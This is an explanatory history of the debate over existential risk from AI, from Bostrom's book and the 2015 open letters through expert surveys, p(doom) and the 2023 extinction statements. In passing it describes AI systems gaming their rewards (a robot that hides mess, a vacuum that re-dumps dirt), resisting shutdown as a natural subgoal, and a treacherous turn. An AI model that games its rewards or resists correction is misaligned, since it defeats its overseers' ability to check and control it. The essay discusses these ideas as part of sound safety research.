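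Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, read Bostrom's book that summer. In August he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he said that people developing it were "summoning the demon". At a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, the other guests tried to talk him out of this view. LeCun, who was at the table, remembered Musk replying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

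By then, several organizations were working on the subject. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. During a taxi ride in Copenhagen, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. That conversation led to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which the two founded with Martin Rees in 2012. Tallinn, Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014.

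FLI held a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people who studied existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the meeting with producing a set of research priorities. FLI published an open letter supporting these priorities on 11 January. It had just over 70 initial signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), including all three founders of DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought the year before. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

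Musk, who had attended the conference, announced a $10 million donation on 15 January. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported his aim as "keeping AI beneficial for humanity". FLI distributed the money as research grants, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. University computer scientists could now get funding to work on AI safety, which had previously been the focus of a few small institutes.

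In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI with Sam Altman, partly out of fear of superintelligence. Altman had written earlier that year that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to advance AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter while at Google, led its research. OpenAI later became one of the companies competing to build superintelligence.

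### Why researchers signed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns of existential catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the benefits of AI, including a possible end to disease and poverty. It then recommends research on "avoiding potential pitfalls". It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, although the institute's stated purpose was to reduce existential risks. Hardly any engineer would dispute its firmest demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

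Tegmark wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that the organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with several colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities. The paper argued that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it covers up a mess instead of removing it.

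The milder wording also avoided insulting the people it was meant to recruit. Russell and colleagues complained that critics had called their concerns "anti-AI", a label they "vigorously" rejected. The document they wrote to accompany the letter starts with jobs, driverless cars and privacy, then sets out technical work that computer scientists would recognise. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects can pass the first check and fail the second by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

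Bostrom's argument appears later in the document, in technical language. Russell and colleagues describe avoiding shutdown as a "natural subgoal" and call for research on systems that would accept correction. The document discusses superintelligence last, next to a quotation from the AAAI panel's sceptical report. A researcher could work on almost any of the problems it lists without believing in an intelligence explosion. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, published the document in 2015.

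LeCun signed the letter, and eight months later he told the BBC that robots taking over the world was "not realistic at all". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though he thought there was ample time to deal with the long-term concerns. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for safety research but is very little evidence of how many researchers feared extinction. Some newspapers and magazines blurred this distinction. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, for example, described the letter as addressing fears of AI "developing beyond human control".

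The approach suited one of Bostrom's purposes. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he says he wanted the book both to draw attention to an existential risk and to make enough progress that people could see specific research projects to pursue.

### The White House's answer

The US government took up the question in 2016. The White House held workshops on AI, invited public comments and received 161. The Future of Life Institute reported that Etzioni used the first workshop to urge officials to concentrate on issues such as jobs and privacy.

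The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, reproduced some of the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, a claim that others disputed that year. But the AAAI also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fear of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become conscious, which Bostrom's argument does not require. A respondent from the aircraft maker Boeing was more worried than most and saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in AGI.

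Bostrom too emphasised practical research in his submission to the government, which recommended four "shovel ready" research topics. They included how to keep a learning system from resisting interruption and how to keep it from gaming its rewards.

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described Good's intelligence explosion and acknowledged the fear that people might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The council reasoned that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

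This is sensible if general AI is a long way off. If it is close, policy depends on whether a government believes the warnings, because one that does might want to slow development down and one that doesn't would have no reason to. The council's report relies on a forecast that general AI is at least decades away, and the covering letter calls its arrival "very unlikely" within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and the forecast now looks too confident.

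The council did recommend watching for milestones. President Obama made a similar point in an interview with *Wired* that autumn, saying it was prudent to look for signs of general intelligence on the horizon so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that the danger would be easy to see, even if the capabilities were. Still, the US government had now discussed human extinction by AI in an official report and judged the risk worth some research funding.

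### The Asilomar principles

Stronger language soon returned. In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier and proposed reassuring the public. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. Many dealt with familiar matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. One required planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, "commensurate with their expected impact". Another called for strict safety measures on systems designed to improve themselves.

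The phrase about expected impact helps explain how so many people could agree. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion could endorse the principle and do almost nothing, while someone who put it at one in ten would have to treat the risk as an emergency. Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

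## Expert surveys and the spread of "p(doom)"

The participants at Asilomar agreed that precautions should be proportionate to a risk's expected impact. Applying that rule requires some idea of how probable the risk is. The best-known poll of the previous year had asked AI researchers only when superintelligence would arrive. Over the next decade, pollsters and forecasters put more effort into asking how likely AI was to end in disaster, and people began to compare their answers under the nickname "p(doom)".

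### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, in an anonymous one-question survey, when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. It sent the survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who thought Bostrom's warnings were getting too much attention. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 chose "more than 25 years", and 20 chose "never". Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

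Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had inferred that they weren't worried by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", so this reasoning counted him as unworried. By the same logic, they argued, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, which would have justified a very different headline.

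Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This survey did ask about harm, but the figure combines existential catastrophe with milder bad outcomes, so it can't serve as an estimate of existential risk. Etzioni conceded that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

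### What 2,778 researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers directly about extremely bad outcomes in surveys led by Katja Grace in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually cite the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The survey's organizers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

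Respondents first had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The table combines figures from the journal article and the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

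| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

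About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Over half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding the research. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019 found a median of 2%, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. But the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The surge of public interest in 2023 therefore didn't reflect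 a sudden loss of confidence among researchers in general.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, and the two funders that Grace and colleagues name have close ties to that movement. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace answers that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also produced a median of 5%, and that about 95% of people who began the survey finished it. This is good evidence that a motivated minority did not create the result.

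Grace concedes a different weakness, which is that the questions cover "disempowerment" as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. The 5% therefore estimates existential risk in roughly Bostrom's wide sense, and nobody knows how much of it is the risk that every human dies. Newspapers that report it as a chance of extinction overstate what researchers said.

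### How the same beliefs give different figures

The means in the table are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 16%. Four of the nine, or 44%, gave at least 10%. These three figures are close to the real results in the second row of the table. If the highest answer were 97% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19% and the median would stay at 5%.

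A journalist could truthfully report any of these three figures, but each would give readers a quite different impression. The median is the middle researcher's estimate. The mean makes sense for someone who has no idea which of the nine is right and weights them equally. Neither shows that a third of the group put the risk at 1% or less.

Wording also affects the answers, sometimes in ways that break the rules of probability. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, but only 5% to a disaster caused by AI in general. The first is one kind of the second, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so chance might explain a small gap. But the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the medians had differed in the same way in 2022. Perhaps people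 find a disaster easier to believe in when the question includes a cause.

Grace and colleagues cite a study of college graduates that found a far larger effect. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers are this suggestible. She argues that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

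The time horizon can change a figure without any change in belief. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% every year should say 1% for the next decade, 9.5% for the next century and 63% for the next thousand years. The figure can also depend on whether it assumes that superintelligence will be built. A person who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 10% chance that it would then destroy humanity by that date, could report 10% with that assumption or 5% without it. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% both with and without a 100-year limit. They may have expected any disaster to come within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

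### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys record first reactions, and the 2023 one took most people about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method from June to October 2022, when it had 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Some were experts in these fields, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. The institute designed four stages of discussion and rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates.

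*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. The median was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among people who studied existential risk in general. These medians are imprecise because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%, and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' interval. The paper found "minimal convergence" over the months of argument.

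One likely reason is that neither side could be proved wrong. Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes when a question resolves, but this one resolves in 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to learn from the result. The two groups may also have reasoned from different starting points. People who are good at short-range forecasting start with how often similar things have happened before, and humanity has never gone extinct, while people persuaded by an argument like Bostrom's start with how a superintelligence would behave, which makes the historical record look irrelevant. Hearing the other side's reasons does not settle which starting point is better.

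In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The groups stayed far apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They were much closer on whether AI would seriously harm humanity over a far longer period, so they disagreed partly about when the harm would come.

### From shorthand to headline

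The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined "p(doom)" in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The term jokingly borrows the notation of probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Only that community and AI researchers used it until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began giving estimates in public. By September 2026, an estimate from one Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, could make news around the world.

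P(doom) probably owes much of its appeal to being a single number, which is easy to quote and compare. But people who quote theirs often don't say what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The paper's survey found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with core ideas in AI safety, so some of the disagreement may come from not knowing the other side's argument, though Yampolskiy and LeCun both know it well.

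In newer surveys, the estimates depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 leading figures from organisations concerned with existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A high figure is to be expected from this group, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

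A month later, about 180 people went to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of them gave before and after the talk. They answered the question in the second row of the table, but were also told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

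Kestin and Soares acknowledge that an audience that turns out for a book with that title doesn't represent the public. More interestingly, an hour of talk shifted newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, which suggests that they had little basis for their original numbers.

Even professional forecasters can misstate what a percentage means. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from LEAP, a panel of experts it questions repeatedly about AI. The report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the figure was the panellists' prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected the wording, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

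### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a government can trust a probability if it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits and can count craters. Estimates of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement because there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing such a judgement as a percentage makes it seem more precise than it is.

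They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because checking this would take a very large number of rare events. Waiting a few years also helps little. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, spread evenly, gives humanity about a 99% chance of surviving the first four years, so its survival to 2026 is barely evidence against that estimate.

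Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They oppose restricting AI development based on these estimates and recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, and the surveys refuted it. Second, she argues that policymakers have to guess anyway, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on how large they expect its benefits and harms to be. She would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision.

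Grace's second point exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. Leaving AI development unrestricted is sensible if the risk is tiny but reckless if it is 10%, so their recommendation also depends on an estimate, even if it is unstated. The National Science and Technology Council had the same difficulty in 2016. But Grace's argument doesn't make the survey figures more accurate. The surveys are strong evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously but weak evidence of its size, so they are too imprecise to settle whether to adopt a policy that is right at 5% and wrong at 0.4%. Economists have since tried to work out how much risk would be worth accepting.

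### The record on AI progress

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-range tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Language models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than the forecasters had predicted, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

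Progress has surprised other forecasters too. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. But AI researchers have not always moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers predicted later dates for 15 of them in the second survey.

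The superforecasters' errors weaken the case for trusting them over experts about AI, since that case rested on their record. The implications for extinction risk depend on why a person's estimate was low. An estimate for this century is roughly the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, multiplied by the probability that it then destroys humanity. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 put the first at 20% and the second at 2%. The result is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the forecaster raises the first number to 90% after seeing rapid progress, the estimate becomes 1.8%, more than four times as high but still below the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022.

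To go much higher, the forecaster would have to change the second number, which depends on whether people can keep control of a superintelligence. Fast progress affects that number indirectly by leaving less time for alignment research. But a forecaster who badly misjudged how soon machines would do advanced mathematics can still be right about whether they will turn against people.

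## The 2023 open letters and the charge that they distract from present harms

Surveys had shown since 2016 that many AI researchers took the danger of extinction seriously, but public debate stayed fairly small until the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model yet, on 14 March. Over the next eleven weeks, two open letters and a famous scientist's resignation made human extinction by AI front-page news. Critics almost immediately objected that the warnings distracted people from harm AI was already doing.

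### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and released about a week later, made a far bolder request than the institute's 2015 letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

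The letter gives many of its reasons as questions, including whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, and whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the body of the letter, although its notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, and the total later reached 31,810. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Few signatories came from the leading laboratories. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute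 then began verifying new signatures.

No leading laboratory paused, and even a willing one would have had trouble knowing which work to stop. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

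### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May to talk freely about the dangers. In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans*, he said he had started worrying about machines replacing people only a few months earlier. He had assumed that the brain worked better than artificial neural networks and that researchers were trying to catch up with it. Then he realised that the algorithm they already had might be better than the brain's, in which case making it bigger would produce something smarter than people.

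This argument is about capability and doesn't explain why a smarter machine would turn against people, so it supplements Bostrom's case without replacing it. Hinton's change of mind mattered more for who he was than for his argument. The 2009 AAAI panel had been able to treat such fears as the concern of futurists and novelists, but nobody could describe Hinton as either. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, still warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and wanted people to concentrate on present problems.

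### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, chose the word "extinction" deliberately. He explained in Heaven, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), that "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, with everyone seeing something different in it. He didn't want anyone to think the signers were worried about economic damage. The word also narrowed the claim. A permanent dictatorship run with AI would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but the statement doesn't cover it unless everyone dies. Hendrycks acknowledged that many signers were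 concerned about other risks too.

The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or policy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports Hendrycks's explanation that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message and divided people who shared the basic concern. Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. According to the accompanying text, the statement was meant to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would learn how many others were worried and know that the others had learned it too.

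More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, whose panel had once proposed a campaign to reassure the public, also signed, as did Daniel Dennett, who had compared the singularity to an urban legend. Meta's leaders did not sign, and LeCun, its chief AI scientist, called the alarm "preposterously ridiculous".

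The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the war in Ukraine and climate change plainly met that standard. They added that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

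A signer could answer that the danger comes from later systems and that preparation takes years, or that closing one company would only help its rivals. Both answers are reasonable, but the second is also very convenient for a chief executive.

### What the newspapers printed

In June 2023, Nerlich searched a news database for articles that used the phrase "existential risk" and mentioned AI (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). The search found over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, starting in 2007. Kurzweil dropped out of the British coverage after that year. Rees and the new Cambridge centre dominated it from 2012, when some tabloids nicknamed the centre the centre for "Terminator studies", and Musk appeared more often from 2015. In 2023, the warnings increasingly came from people who built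 AI systems.

A search like this finds only articles that use a particular phrase, so it can miss reports of the pause letter, which didn't contain it. It also can't show that coverage of extinction crowded out other subjects, because Nerlich did not count articles about bias or surveillance for comparison. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a separate study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential themes.

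### "Not with the artifacts but with their builders"

The pause letter's notes cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. "Stochastic parrots" is the paper's term for programs that string together likely words without understanding them. The paper's four listed authors rejected the letter within days. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Mitchell, had led Google's research on AI ethics. Gebru had left the company in a dispute over the paper.

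Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, committing "massive data theft", flooding the world with synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted a law requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work had been taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' outputs.

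Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes software sound like the responsible party. If a chatbot defames someone, a company chose to release it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. This point holds whether or not anyone has been distracted from present harms. A person who fears extinction can accept it, and the letter itself called for liability for harm caused by AI.

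Gebru and colleagues overstated their criticism when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It raised the problem of propaganda and called for watermarks, a proposal they said they agreed with. But they were right about workers and data, because the letter mentioned neither exploited labour nor the taking of people's work.

Their statement blames longtermism, which they call a "dangerous ideology". Gebru later developed this argument with the philosopher Émile Torres, who also co-wrote the history that divides existential risk research into three waves. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they see behind the movement: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same dream of a technological utopia motivates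 both the race to build AGI and many of the warnings about it.

The history is partly right, since Bostrom did first circulate his paper among the Extropians. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and a person can reject all seven beliefs and still object to the death of eight billion people.

The leading scientific journal *Nature* joined the critics in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute's extract from it contains two objections. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that talk of doomsday lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves out other communities. The editors wanted meetings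 such as the upcoming British summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people at particular risk of them.

### Who gains from the warnings?

An essay in the science magazine Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer is that calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with immediate harms. On this view, and in the opinion of *Nature*'s editors, the warnings work as hype and keep regulation away.

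An article on the news site The Conversation makes nearly the opposite charge, that established companies have a motive to spread fear and bring in regulation because competitors can copy systems like ChatGPT from published research. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the firms they were meant to restrain. For example, a hypothetical $5 million licence fee would put a company with $5 million out of business, while a company with $5 billion could easily pay it.

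The two charges can both be true if companies want to accept one kind of rule in place of another. A firm might welcome licences for future superhuman systems while resisting laws on copyright or biased hiring software today. This suspicion has some basis, since Altman supported licences for the most advanced models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023.

Commercial self-interest is a poor explanation for the other signers. Hinton gave up a job to speak, and professors of climate science gain nothing from barriers to entry in AI. Arguments that machines could cause extinction also predate all of these companies by decades. The charge of distraction can serve a company's interests too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta, like OpenAI, had an interest in avoiding restrictions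 on its plans for more powerful models.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. But this comparison misses the critics' point. Tobacco companies played down deaths that were already occurring, and critics accuse AI companies of playing down present harms by talking about deaths that may never occur.

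Someone's motive is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The same was true when critics revived the marketing charge in September 2026.

### Would it be wrong to be distracted?

People who call concern about extinction a "distraction" are making two claims. The first, which researchers can test, is that attention to extinction reduces attention to bias, fraud or exploitation. The second is a judgement that these harms deserve the attention more. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, moving some effort away from biased hiring software could be the right decision, and few people would call it a distraction. The charge therefore depends on the risk being small, which the two sides dispute.

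Other parts of the criticism do not depend on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Even if fear of extinction doubled public concern about bias, Gebru and colleagues would still want companies held responsible, and *Nature*'s editors would still want more people included in the discussion.

Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, first answered the editors on the question of importance in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), written with the historian Matthew Connelly. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. Price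 thinks the standard for AI should be much stricter because AI might kill eight billion people.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to how much risk is acceptable from AI that could threaten the species. About 100,000 flights take off each day, or 36.5 million a year, and there are roughly three serious accidents a year. That is one per 12 million flights, which Price rounds to one in 10 million and treats as an upper limit on acceptable risk.

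Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) conclude that the threat is low, citing median forecasts of 0.38% and 3% from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But even the lower figure, from the superforecasters, is 38,000 times Price's limit, so whether it seems reassuring or alarming depends on what readers compare it with.

Under Price's rule, anyone who dismisses the danger bears the burden of proof. *Nature*'s editors would have needed strong grounds for thinking the probability was tiny, and Price found no sign that they had any. Even the economist Tyler Cowen, who generally disagrees with the people he calls "doomsters", complained in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors dismissed the concern without engaging with it.

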